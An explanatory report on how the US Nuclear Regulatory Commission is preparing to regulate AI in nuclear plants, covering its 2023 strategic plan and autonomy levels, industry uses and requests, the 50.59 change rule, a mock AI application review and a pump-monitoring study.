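# The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the nuclear industry on AI in plant operations

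## How the NRC oversees reactors and what its AI plan says

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power and nuclear materials. Since 2021, its staff have been working out how to evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) in the plants they oversee. Over the same period, the companies that own and supply those plants have adopted AI tools, mostly for work that needs no NRC approval, and have asked the agency to keep its rules flexible. The NRC is usually described as cautious and the industry as impatient, a description that can be checked against what each has written. The NRC's main document on the subject is its strategic plan of May 2023.

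### Who answers for a reactor

The NRC (2025) describes its work as issuing licences, conducting inspections, making and enforcing regulations, and planning for incidents. The company that holds the NRC licence for a plant, known as the licensee, runs the plant and is responsible for its safety. The NRC also examines and licenses each operator who works the controls. A licensee that installs an AI system is responsible for what the system does.

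How closely the NRC examines a piece of equipment depends largely on what would happen if it failed. Safety-related equipment is needed to shut down a reactor, keep it cooled or contain radioactivity in an accident. The category includes emergency cooling pumps but not normally software that sorts maintenance requests.

NRC documents also differ in legal weight. Only laws, regulations, licences and orders bind a licensee. A regulatory guide describes one acceptable way to meet a regulation, and a licensee may propose another. The AI plan, NUREG-2261, belongs to the NUREG series of numbered technical reports, which are not binding.

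### Automation, autonomy and the five levels

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027, ending in September 2027. The plan defines AI as a machine that is not limited to predefined results and scenarios, and that can imitate how people perceive, plan, learn or act physically. Such a system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The staff adapted this definition from a 2021 defence act. It is broad enough to include both a language model that drafts reports and a small statistical model trained to recognise the sound of a healthy pump.

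A reactor protection system already shuts the reactor down without waiting for a person when a measurement passes a fixed limit. The NRC calls this automation because the system follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. In an autonomous system, training an algorithm on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. Unlike a protection system, a trained model has no written rule that a reviewer can read and test at its limit. A system could fall between the two definitions if a trained model detected a fault and then triggered a fixed shutdown sequence, because training would determine when the system acts but not what it does.

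The NRC sorts uses of AI into five "notional" (provisional) levels, which it describes in general terms. The NRC's *Fiscal Years 2023-2027 Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Comment Resolution Matrix*, a table of public comments on a 2022 draft and the staff's replies, helps show what the levels would mean in a plant.

- Level 0 is the absence of AI. An ordinary reactor protection system belongs here, although no human takes part when it acts.
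- Level 1 ("insight") covers AI that assists people with work that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control. Software that sorts employees' reports of minor equipment problems is an example.
- Level 2 ("collaboration") covers recommendations that could affect safety, security or control and that a person vets and carries out. A model might advise operators to reduce power because a coolant pump is vibrating oddly, and the operators would decide.
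- Level 3 ("operation") covers algorithms that decide and act under human oversight. Dan Solitz, a member of the public, asked the NRC about a system that would calculate how far the fuel had burned and withdraw control rods to compensate. A trained system that did this while operators watched would sit at Level 3.
- Level 4 ("fully autonomous") covers algorithms that operate and adapt a system without relying on human intervention or oversight. One could imagine a small reactor at a remote site whose trained controller follows the demand for electricity with nobody supervising it.

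Higher levels mean less reliance on people and so, in the NRC's words, "may require greater regulatory scrutiny". The principle is plausible, but the scale combines how much a human does, which separates Levels 2, 3 and 4, with whether the AI could affect safety, which is the main difference between Levels 1 and 2. Many uses of AI could affect safety. Bradley Fox of NuclearN, which sells AI software to nuclear plants, told the NRC that his company already had a product running at Level 1. He said one could argue that even a search algorithm "could" affect safety, and that inspectors would interpret the word differently. The NRC agreed that clear guidance would help, but replied that it could not yet say which applications would need approval. It kept the word "could" and added that it would consider "multiple criteria" in deciding how involved to be at each level.

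Ross Moore of Oklo, a reactor developer, thought that Level 4 might blend AI with automation, which the NRC already had rules for. The staff answered that Level 4 covers only autonomy that comes from AI, and made no changes. So a reactor that runs itself by prewritten rules, without AI, stays at Level 0 however few people attend it, because the levels don't measure staffing.

### Five goals and fifteen technical concerns

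The first of the plan's five goals is to have the staff ready to make regulatory decisions about AI, with any guidance and inspection procedures they need. To support that goal, the NRC also set out to create a steering committee and a staff forum on AI, to build partnerships with industry, other agencies and foreign regulators, and to hire and train people who understand the technology. The fifth goal, which also supports the first, is for the staff to try AI on their own problems so that they learn how people test AI models before they have to review one.

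Under the first goal, the NRC lists fifteen technical topics for its future reviews without defining them. Some are familiar, such as security, bias and data quality, but others need explanation.

Explainability is the degree to which a person can find out why a system produced a given output. Robustness means that the output stays sound when inputs are noisy, missing or unusual. This is hard to show for reactors because serious accidents are rare, so operating records contain few of them. Data drift is a gradual change in the incoming data, away from the data used in training. For example, when a plant replaces a sensor or a pump ages, the training data may no longer match normal operation. The resulting loss of accuracy is one form of what the NRC calls "fielded performance degradation". Domain adaptation is the related problem of moving a model to a new setting, such as from the reactor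 that supplied its training data to a similar one elsewhere.

Verification checks that developers built a system to its specification, and validation checks that it does the intended job in real conditions. A trained model can pass verification but fail validation if the specification left out something that matters in the plant. Assurance processes are the documented checks that give a reviewer reason to be confident in the result.

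The entries on model maintenance and life cycle management extend all this beyond approval. If a licensee retrains a model on new data, the model in the plant is no longer exactly the one the NRC reviewed. The NRC cited both entries in reply to Fox's question about how AI would fit with software quality assurance, the checks that plants already apply to their software.

None of the fifteen has a threshold or a test that an applicant could pass. The plan contains no requirements, and the NRC told Fox that it was "not intended to be guidance to applicants or licensees". Any guidance or new regulation, "if needed", would go through the agency's usual procedures.

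The NRC's *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* sets out the schedule. Its tasks include finding gaps in the existing rules, surveying AI standards, developing a framework for evaluating safety and security, and setting up a way to learn early what companies intend to submit. A separate task covers AI-enabled autonomous operation. In Revision 0, since followed by Revision 1, the staff expected a contractor's final report on how strictly to treat different levels of autonomy by the end of 2026. They listed the date for any resulting guidance or rules as "TBD" and warned that the work could run past fiscal year 2027. A licensee that wanted a Level 3 system in 2023 therefore had only the general rules for plant equipment to follow, with no rules or guidance specific to AI.

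### How the NRC made the plan

The work began in 2021, when the NRC tried to find out what the industry was doing with AI. In April it published a survey on AI in plant operations, and between June and November it held three public workshops. It also commissioned a study from Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, and published it in February 2022 as *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (NUREG/CR-7294). The laboratory reviewed the data that plants hold, the main types of algorithm and their possible uses, from diagnosing faults to planning maintenance, and reported the survey's results.

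By the time of that study, some licensees had stopped using the NRC-endorsed method of showing that their maintenance was effective. They were trying one from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, that relied more on data and risk trends. To do their inspections, the NRC's resident inspectors, who are stationed at the plants, then had to catch up with the industry and understand the analytical tools behind the new method, including AI.

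The NRC released a draft of the plan for comment in July 2022 and held a public meeting on it that August. Brian Golchert of Westinghouse, a reactor supplier, feared that future regulators would "what if us to death", demanding so many checks and uncertainty studies that AI would not be worth the cost. The NRC replied that it understood the concern and would involve industry throughout. Golchert also asked whether a company that uses AI to design a component, but tests the finished product in the old way, must submit the AI for review. The staff added the word "design" to the plan to clarify that they would consider such uses, but deferred the question of whether the AI must be submitted.

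Ian Davis of X-energy, which is developing a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, asked how far industry could take part. The staff said that the forum on AI was internal, but that they would discuss possible pilot projects with outsiders in public. Davis also pointed out that operators cause some plant events, so a designer might use AI to take the human partly out of the loop and make the plant safer. To judge that proposal, the NRC would have to measure the trustworthiness of both the human and the AI. The NRC answered only that it would consider the trustworthiness of AI when it developed its framework, and made no change in response. Its answer did not address the trustworthiness of human operators. If reviewers examine an AI system's errors without asking how often people err at the same task, they may reject a system that would have been an improvement. However, a new AI system lacks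 the decades of recorded experience that exist for human operators.

In these exchanges, the staff were willing to change wording and were not refusing anything, but they were slow to commit on substance. When Vaibhav Yadav of Idaho National Laboratory asked for concrete objectives and timelines, the staff said they had not planned that level of detail for the document. The project plan later provided the dates.

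### The workshops since 2021

The staff continued the workshops after the plan came out. According to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page, the aims are to agree on terminology, learn what data each side holds, find uses worth developing together and share lessons from current projects. The fourth workshop, in September 2023, started from the autonomy levels. The NRC has held one every September since, including the seventh on September 15, 2026, and added shorter symposia in March 2025 and March 2026. The 2024 workshop drew about 430 participants from 12 countries, according to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*. Lamb wrote that the series was meant to prepare for safety reviews of future AI applications and support the project plan.

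The workshops let companies show the NRC staff what they are planning before they file an application, and let the staff discuss their thinking before it becomes guidance. The meetings are not a formal consultation. In its notice for the 2025 workshop, the NRC invited questions and comments but said it was "not actively soliciting comments towards regulatory decisions".

### The agency's own use of AI

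In October 2023 the NRC's chair, Christopher Hanson, asked the staff how AI could improve the agency's own work. The staff replied in *Advancing the Use of Artificial Intelligence at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Furstenau, 2024), a paper to the commissioners numbered SECY-24-0035, which reported that 23 offices had proposed 61 uses. The staff judged that 36 suited current AI tools and that the other 25 did not need AI. Many of the 36 were office tasks such as summarising meeting transcripts. The paper also proposed a new agency-wide strategy for the NRC's internal use of AI, to "complement" the 2023 plan. By September 2024 the NRC had divided the work between its research office, which followed licensees' use of AI, and its chief information officer, who was building the agency's own.

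The NRC published its internal AI strategy on September 29, 2025, to meet a presidential order and White House instructions on federal agencies' use of AI. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* set goals for staff productivity, training, data and computing infrastructure, and listed reviewing licence renewals and preparing for inspections among the uses of AI. Since an executive order of September 29, 2026, the agency has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in its communications. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page, the new term refers to the same technologies.

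In November 2026 the inventory in the NRC's *How We Are Using SI* showed two entries in use: SimplifAI, which retrieves and drafts text, and Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Staff were still testing or acquiring others, including ChatGPT Enterprise. In FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), Basia Sall, the chief data officer, said the agency had taken "small steps" because adopting AI too fast would have set it back. Three months later she said that AI was already shortening licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

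The NRC has two documents called an AI strategic plan. The 2025 plan does not appear to replace the older one, NUREG-2261, although the agency's main AI page lists only the 2025 plan among its accomplishments. The newer plan (Flanders) contains no autonomy levels and no framework for judging a licensee's AI. In June 2025, Hall and Bales (2025), in *NRC and Artificial Intelligence*, presented NUREG-2261 as the agency's "external" strategy. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, was still referring to future revisions of NUREG-2261's project plan five days before the new strategy came out.

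Both of those presentations predate the 2025 strategy, so they cannot show whether the 2023 plan is still in force. In November 2026, however, the NRC still treated the project plan as current when describing its preparations for AI in the industry, and it has posted no notice withdrawing NUREG-2261. The 2023 plan most likely continues to direct the staff's work on AI in plants until September 2027, alongside the 2025 strategy for the agency's own tools. The plan is only a programme of work for the staff and has never bound licensees.

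## What plants use AI for and what the industry asks of the NRC

US plants have mostly adopted AI without waiting for the NRC's framework, because most of their uses need no approval. At the NRC's September 2025 workshop, Slider and Voelsing (2025), speaking for NEI, reported "hundreds of use cases" across all plant departments in *Nuclear Industry Use of AI*. Many of these help staff find information or automate routine office work. Slider and Voelsing added that people check the output and make the decisions. If so, nothing in ordinary use reaches Level 3 or 4 of the NRC's scale. A tool is then at Level 2 if its advice could affect safety, and otherwise at Level 1. The NRC's plan defines the levels but doesn't assign products to them, so these placements are based on its definitions.

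### Finding and drafting documents

Atomic Canyon, a Californian startup, launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) in August 2026. It developed the tool with the industry bodies NEI, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which plants share operating experience. According to *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), INPO sponsored the project, EPRI managed it, and five plant owners sat on the oversight committee.

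When a worker types a question in ordinary language, the software searches NRC guides, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI reports, and a language model writes an answer from the passages found. *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes a second assistant that searches records of past events by meaning instead of by keyword. Nuclear Engineering International reports that each answer includes citations the worker can check.

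At Diablo Canyon in California, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs an earlier Atomic Canyon product on its own processors, with no cloud connection, so that internal documents stay on site. In The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, argued that document search carries little risk because a worker who finds nothing can go back to the old way of searching. That only helps when the worker notices the failure, and a wrong summary or a search that misses the one relevant event can look just like a good answer. The source documents stay unchanged, so a worker can catch a bad summary by checking them, but this won't reveal a document that the search left out.

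Looking up a rule is a Level 1 use. NIVA's third assistant, still in development, would propose plans for dealing with degraded equipment. A poor plan for a safety-related pump could affect safety, so this assistant is at Level 2.

Other tools check or write documents. NEI and Jensen Hughes, an engineering consultancy, set up a six-month pilot of software that collects the requirements that apply to a draft NRC submission and assesses how well the draft meets each one. Licensing staff can then revise the draft. Nuclearn, whose chief executive, Bradley Fox, queried the wording of Level 1 in 2022, sells software that researches and drafts engineering and licensing paperwork.

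### Sorting problem reports

Plant workers report every problem they find, from cracked pavement to a fault in the reactor, and someone has to judge how serious each one is and who should deal with it. According to the NRC agendas, Exelon, whose nuclear plants now belong to Constellation, used two of the 2021 workshops to describe its work on automating this process.

Nuclearn has taken on two classifications with legal consequences: whether an equipment failure counts against the plant's maintenance record under NRC rules, and whether the licensee must report an event to the NRC. Fox's *Automating 50.59s with AI* describes how the software takes in the account of the problem, suggests an answer, completes the form, and can assist staff who make the determination.

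Sorting reports about pavements is Level 1 work. But if a model sorts all the reports, some will describe serious faults in dull language. If the model files one of these as routine, staff may not look at it again for weeks, so such a tool fits better at Level 2. Even there, the human check depends on how carefully people read the reports that the model marked unimportant.

### Planning the fuel

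Reactor fuel must stay within thermal limits, which cap the heat it produces so that its metal cladding stays intact. Engineers forecast how close the core will come to those limits and leave margin in case the forecast is wrong. Blue Wave AI Labs worked with Constellation and Southern Nuclear on ThermalLimits.ai, which makes such forecasts for boiling water reactors, in which water boils in the core. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave the three companies an innovation award for it (Nuclear News, *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*, 2025). Blue Wave's tools learn from data that plants already log for compliance and monitoring, its representative said on The Atomic Show. Fuel engineers use the forecast to decide how much fresh fuel to load and how to run the core. With a more accurate forecast, they can leave less margin and buy less fuel.

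Westinghouse presented a related tool, ACE, in March 2025. When a plant refuels, engineers must choose where in the core to put each new and partly used fuel assembly, and there are far too many possible arrangements to try one by one. ACE uses machine learning to search for good ones. Engineers must still run the plant's usual safety analysis on the arrangement they choose. Brian Golchert of Westinghouse had asked the NRC about this kind of design work in 2022, and the staff left his question open.

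Both tools belong at Level 2, since the core's layout and operation affect safety and engineers vet the tools' advice. A bad forecast would probably cost money before it endangered anyone, because the plant also monitors the core while running and can reduce power as the core nears a limit.

### Predicting equipment failures

In predictive maintenance, a model monitors readings such as vibration and temperature and warns when a machine departs from its normal pattern. Maintenance engineers then decide whether to inspect it. Constellation uses AI for this, and Luminant piloted wireless sensors with predictive software at its Comanche Peak plant in Texas, according to Verdantix's *Nuclear’s Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI*. Lamb recorded that X-energy, whose reactors are still in development, told the 2024 workshop about models that forecast equipment health. A warning is Level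 1 if it concerns an office ventilation fan and Level 2 if it concerns an emergency cooling pump.

*How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2026) describes how software can review component inspection data during a maintenance shutdown and flag possible defects, while qualified staff make the final decision. Slider and Voelsing expected the industry's first AI submissions to the NRC to involve image and pattern recognition, with generative AI coming later. One likely reason is that a reviewer can test a model that sorts images into "crack" and "no crack" against images with known answers. EPRI (2025) described the accuracy of generative AI as "harder to pinpoint".

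### When a change needs NRC approval

The NRC's rule on plant changes, 10 CFR 50.59, applies to changes of all kinds and does not mention AI. It lets a licensee alter its plant or procedures, or run a test, without prior approval as long as the effect on the plant described in its safety analysis report stays small. Licensees usually follow an NEI guide, NEI 96-07, which has three steps.

1. In the applicability determination, staff ask whether 50.59 governs the change at all, since other rules cover matters such as security plans.
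2. In screening, they ask whether the change could adversely affect a function or procedure that the report describes, or is a test that the report leaves out.
3. In the evaluation, they answer eight questions. These include whether the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an important piece of equipment malfunctioning, and whether it could create a new type of accident.

A licensee must apply to amend its licence if any answer in the evaluation is "yes", or if the change alters the technical specifications, which are the operating limits and test requirements attached to the licence. Few changes need a full evaluation. Fox's slides suggest that there are about a hundred applicability determinations and ten screenings for each one.

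Suppose a plant wants to install a document assistant. The plant's safety analysis report doesn't describe how staff search their files, and the assistant changes neither equipment nor operating procedures. The 50.59 review would normally end at the first or second step. If an engineer later rewrites a procedure because of something the assistant found, the new procedure needs its own 50.59 review.

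Suppose the plant has also trained a model to classify an emergency cooling pump as healthy or faulty from vibration readings. If engineers keep every existing test and use the model's warnings only to inspect the pump sooner, the change would probably pass screening. If they want to skip a scheduled test whenever the model classifies the pump as healthy, the change would need a full evaluation, because the model might miss a fault that the test would have caught. The engineers would have to show that the change makes the pump no more than minimally more likely to fail. For that they need to know how often the model misses faults, which is hard to measure because such pumps seldom fail. The licensee would have to apply for an amendment if it lacked that evidence, or if the technical specifications fix the test interval.

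Both uses involve the same model and differ only in the plant's reliance on it. "More than minimally" is also a firmer threshold than the "could" in the NRC's autonomy levels, which are not part of a 50.59 review.

Nuclearn wants to automate these reviews too. At the 2025 workshop, Fox showed a screening by Claude Opus 4.1, a general-purpose model from that year. The screening had four questions, but he said that NEI 96-07 has two. His own company's software makes more than 80 separate calls to language models for the first step alone. Fox had an interest in showing that a general model falls short, and newer models may do better. He called the first two steps of his own product "deployable today". He said the full evaluation definitely sped up engineers' research, but that its technical rigour was "maybe" satisfactory. If a tool that drafts screenings wrongly screens out a change and the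 engineer agrees, the NRC will not review that change before the plant makes it. By the NRC's definitions, that is a reason to place the tool at Level 2, even though it looks like office software.

### Four reactors or most of the fleet

Published counts of AI use differ widely. In a Fierce Network opinion piece, *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, Steve Saunders counted four US reactors with AI in "live operational environments": two of Constellation's, one of PG&E's and one at Purdue University. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and that most had accepted, according to extracts in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

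Saunders and *Spectrum* count different things. Saunders stresses uses close to the reactor, such as monitoring core temperatures, and leaves out NIVA. *Spectrum* includes access to document assistants, which it says "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Constellation, an early user of NIVA, operates 21 reactors, so by *Spectrum*'s measure that company alone could exceed Saunders's total several times over. Saunders's list is also inconsistent. It includes Purdue's research reactor, which is not among the 94 that generate power, and Diablo Canyon, where PG&E's publicised tool searches documents. Many more plants should be on the list if document search qualifies.

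Figures for the vendor Nuclearn add to the confusion because one counts reactors and another counts partners. Fox claimed "65 + reactors worldwide" in 2025, and a year later *Spectrum* reported more than 65 US partners, including NuScale, a reactor developer. The counts may also leave out general office software. Southern Nuclear has more than 850 active users of Microsoft's Copilot, according to the American Nuclear Society (ANS) article *AI at work*. *Spectrum*'s larger figure is the better guide to how many plants have access to some AI, but a plant's acceptance of an offer is weak evidence of how much its staff use it.

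### How good the evidence of savings is

The best-supported savings figure is for fuel and core tools. Cipher News' *Nuclear AI* reported in 2024 that, according to the US Energy Department, Blue Wave's software was saving millions of dollars per reactor per year at two Constellation plants. The software was part of a department project, so the department is not an independent source. Blue Wave projected savings of up to $80 million a year across all 32 US boiling water reactors, or $2.5 million each. That is in line with the department's statement, but it assumes that the other reactors would save as much.

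Most of the numbers for document search are baselines or goals. PG&E estimated that Diablo Canyon's staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching records, or roughly seven full-time jobs. The company expected the tool to cut that time "way down". *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes its aim of reducing searches from hours to seconds. Slides from ANS Savannah River give an estimated saving from Copilot of three hours per user per month, less than 2 per cent of a full-time worker's hours.

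NIVA went through a six-month pilot, but the launch coverage in World Nuclear News and Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) included no error rate or measured saving. Even a sponsored article, Martin and Tylecote's *AI in nuclear operations* (2026), described nuclear utilities' results as "mixed".

### What the industry wants from the NRC

NEI's main request has hardly changed. At the September 2024 workshop, it advocated a flexible framework that would encourage innovation while keeping AI safe and transparent. A year later, Slider and Voelsing asked for a framework that was also "graded", with more scrutiny for uses where more is at stake. They argued that there are many kinds of AI and that plants rely on it to very different degrees. The NRC's autonomy levels are based on much the same principle. NEI did not propose boundaries between the grades in its slides, and the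 NRC has also left them open.

NEI also asked the NRC to release documents in formats that AI software can use. It was working with the staff on this and called the agency's help "extremely valuable". In March 2026, Voelsing returned with Jeanne Johnston of Southern Company to report lessons from RegCheckr, NEI's pilot of AI for regulatory work.

In the closing discussion of the 2024 workshop, industry participants asked the NRC to consider regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies and the agency would work together on the use of AI in safety-related applications. The NRC staff's own presentation that day also raised the possibility of a pilot programme. A sandbox could supply evidence that is now missing. ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in an international project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency saw considerable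 value in AI for real-time monitoring but found it hard to justify technically.

These requests stem from worries about labour, paperwork and cost. Lauderdale told Axios that, given the shortage of engineers, he saw no way for the industry to meet its growth goals without generative AI. Jerrold Vincent, Nuclearn's co-founder, pointed to ageing equipment, an ageing workforce and intricate regulations. Both sell AI to plants, but *Spectrum* also described the workforce as quickly shrinking.

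The industry is less united on how far AI should go. Lauderdale told The Markup that there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now". He didn't expect that to change for a very long time, and said that riskier applications would need "guardrails and regulation". In Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, a researcher named Primer also wanted people to keep control of decisions with serious consequences. In his 2022 comments to the NRC, by contrast, Ian Davis of X-energy was open to a smaller role for operators. The companies that asked for sandboxes also had safety-related uses in mind, though testing a tool that advises operators would be consistent with Lauderdale's position.

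The industry also has not settled who should write the guidance. At the 2025 workshop, Dennis asked companies whether they would prefer guidance from the NRC or from the industry itself. In its slides that day, NEI supported "development of" a framework but did not say who should develop it.

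## How the NRC would review an AI system that affects safety

NRC staff judge an application against the regulations, usually with the help of regulatory guides. The agency wrote most of these documents without AI in mind, so in June 2023 it began checking whether they could accommodate AI. Its contractor, the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), examined the regulations and more than 500 guides, and the NRC published the results in October 2024. The NRC describes its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI but says more guidance may help in some areas. Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who leads this work, called the regulations "fairly flexible enough", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

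### What the existing guides leave out

For each guide, SwRI asked whether a company could use AI in the work the guide covered, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow that, and whether it gave a reviewer enough help to evaluate the AI. Nuclear Engineering International reported that SwRI found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories.

Five of the categories concern people. Many guides imply that an operator or technician will take some action, and the largest category covers such actions in periodic testing, monitoring and reporting. For example, a guide might describe a technician taking a monthly reading from a pump. A model that reads the same sensor continuously might serve the purpose better, but a reviewer could not tell from the guide whether the model was acceptable.

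Radiation safety is a harder case because the guides, and the NRC requirements behind them, reserve certain tasks for certified professionals. A language model could keep track of the rules and draft reports, but new guidance alone could not allow it to do the reserved tasks. SwRI also asked whether operators should still train on controls that AI had taken over, and whether the AI should be able to hand control back to them. If a plant ran itself, the guides on keeping control rooms habitable might need to focus on protecting equipment.

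The other three categories concern the software. SwRI judged the guidance generally insufficient for evaluating calculations made with AI. It also expected AI in safety systems to need extra testing before a plant starts up. It thought the guides on safety-related software were adequate but might need a supplement.

The regulations themselves contain fewer obstacles. Most require an action without specifying who must perform it, and most leave the method of calculation open. The exceptions are the rules for modeling emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (a metal's resistance to cracking). These call for physics-based models, so a neural network trained only on data would presumably not qualify.

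### What kind of guidance to write

SwRI recommended general guides on problems that many of the 71 share, such as data quality and testing for rare events. It also suggested a pilot programme on a technology the industry is likely to use. An NRC working group then considered nine ways to proceed, which Dennis presented in September 2025.

The group preferred five of the options: a technical report in the NUREG series, a research information letter, interim staff guidance, a desk guide for staff, and a single "universal" regulatory guide on AI. It ranked four lowest: revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry-wide AI standards, making no change, and starting a new rulemaking.

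Dennis based this ranking on the known uses of AI and the maturity of the technology in the nuclear sector. He did not argue against each of the four separately, but some of the reasons are easy to infer. A rulemaking usually takes years, and the NRC would be setting requirements for safety uses that hardly exist yet. Making no change has a more immediate drawback. Dennis noted that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to tell whether an application is complete. AI standards would not help much, since SwRI had found that they did not readily address the gaps.

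The group advised each part of the agency to choose the form of guidance that suits its own use case, starting with topics such as online monitoring. A desk guide might suit inspectors but would not help someone develop a cybersecurity plan. This approach is less uniform than the one SwRI had recommended. It should produce usable guidance sooner, but two NRC offices might ask for different evidence about similar models.

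### A mock application

The NRC had two national laboratories rehearse a review to find out what one would involve. Argonne prepared an application for an AI system, and Sandia developed a way to evaluate it. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the exercise.

The AI system diagnoses faults in equipment that purifies liquid sodium, which some advanced reactors use as a coolant. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024) describes how this equipment works at an Argonne test facility. A pump sends a small part of the sodium to a "cold trap", which cools it to just above freezing point. Impurities dissolve less well in cooler sodium, so they come out of solution and stick to a steel mesh. A heat exchanger cools the sodium on its way in and warms it on its way out. No sensor touches the sodium there, so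 the software has to use readings from thermometers on the outside of the pipes.

The diagnosis begins with a physics model of the equipment. Engineers calibrate the model on training data and estimate the uncertainty in the model and the sensors. During operation, the software compares the model's predictions with the measurements and treats a divergence as a symptom. It then combines the symptoms with each fault's prior probability (how likely the fault was before any symptom appeared) to rank the possible faults, which can include a faulty thermometer as well as a blocked cold trap.

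In Sandia's evaluation, reviewers first used a checklist to decide whether the safety analysis report was ready for review, rating each of five subjects on a four-level scale. They then asked the system a broader question about each subject.

| Subject | Lowest level on the checklist | Highest level on the checklist | Question in the full evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | High confidence after tests with end users, with strong estimates of uncertainty | How well does the model perform its task? |
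| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Continuous testing | Will deployment bring surprises? |
| Transparency | Black box | Users have an accurate mental model of the system | Is the model correct? |
| Safety and security | Unknown | High confidence in the system's integrity | Can someone subvert the model or its infrastructure? |
| Usability | None | Intuitive, and adapts to the user and task | Could people misread it or trust it too much? |

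The reviewers then asked for more information. Some of their questions were common ones about building models, such as how Argonne had divided its data between training and testing, and how accuracy varied with each input. But seven of the twelve questions that Vilim and colleagues listed were about using the system in a plant. The reviewers asked how good it had to be before deployment, how to set the detection threshold and the prior probabilities, and when to recalibrate. They also asked how the software diagnoses a sensor fault, and how its advice fits into normal maintenance procedures.

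Vilim and colleagues concluded that developers should consider deployment while building the AI, and that applicants would be more thorough if they knew the criteria in advance. They warned that the best-performing model may not make the safest system. The AI's required accuracy should follow from its effect on the system's safety, but they left that calculation to future work.

The exercise was a fairly easy test because it used a physics model, whose equations a reviewer can inspect. A neural network would probably have raised more questions about transparency. The team expected to publish its report in early 2026 and presented a draft that March, according to the NRC's workshop page. No final version seems to have appeared since.

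### Why thresholds and prior probabilities matter

A made-up example shows why reviewers asked about these two settings. Suppose that 1 reading in 1,000 reflects a real fault, and that a monitor catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy readings. Of 100,000 readings, 100 reflect a fault and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 healthy readings. The probability that an alarm is right is therefore

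95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087,

or about 9%. The monitor is no worse than its specification, but healthy readings are so common that a small error rate on them swamps the real faults.

If 1 reading in 100 reflected a fault, about 49% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. An applicant who guesses the wrong prior probability of a fault can badly misjudge how much to trust an alarm.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more faults. Suppose a stricter setting cuts false alarms to 0.1% of healthy readings and catches only 80% of faults. About 44% of alarms would then be real, but the monitor would miss 20 faults in every 100 instead of 5. Which setting is safer depends on what a missed fault could lead to and on whether staff start to ignore a monitor whose alarms are usually false.

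### The NRC's own test

NRC researchers ran into the same problem when they built a monitor themselves. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring* (2025), Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues used a training simulator of a boiling water reactor to study its recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core. They chose seven readings to monitor: the reactor's power, and the flow and two seal pressures for each of two pumps.

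The researchers trained one neural network on about four hours of normal full-power operation, with readings taken every second. It compresses a short stretch of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. The network learns to do this well for normal data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that something has changed. A second network identifies the fault. It was trained on simulated examples of six malfunctions, three for each of the two pumps: a runaway pump, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure.

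The team first set the alarm threshold at the largest error the detector had made on its training data. Ordinary variation could then trigger the alarm, so they doubled the threshold. With that setting, the detector detected the malfunction in all 27 one-hour test runs, and the second network identified it correctly each time. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 42.5 seconds.

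Villarreal and colleagues did not report a false-alarm rate for the doubled threshold, and 27 hours of simulation was too short to establish a very low one. A monitor that makes a judgement every second makes 86,400 a day, so even a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 judgements would produce a false alarm nearly every day.

The team then simulated a seventh fault, a leaking heat exchanger tube, and the detector could not distinguish it from normal operation because the seven readings did not capture the leak's effects. They trained a new version of the second network to recognise the leak, but it performed worse than the original, and adding the leak interfered with learning the first six faults.

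Two proposed safeguards would probably have missed the leak too, because the inputs looked normal. SwRI wanted AI systems to detect inputs very different from their training data. Participants in RegLab, the Nuclear Energy Agency exercise that ANS reported on, suggested "tight boundaries" to keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on. They also wanted plants to maintain defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. That is more promising, since another sensor or an ordinary inspection might have found the leak.

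The successful results also have limits. All the data came from the simulator at full power, and the malfunctions used for training began instantly. Villarreal and colleagues did not know how the networks would handle a fault that develops slowly, or the noisy, irregular data of a real plant.

### Matching the review to the risk

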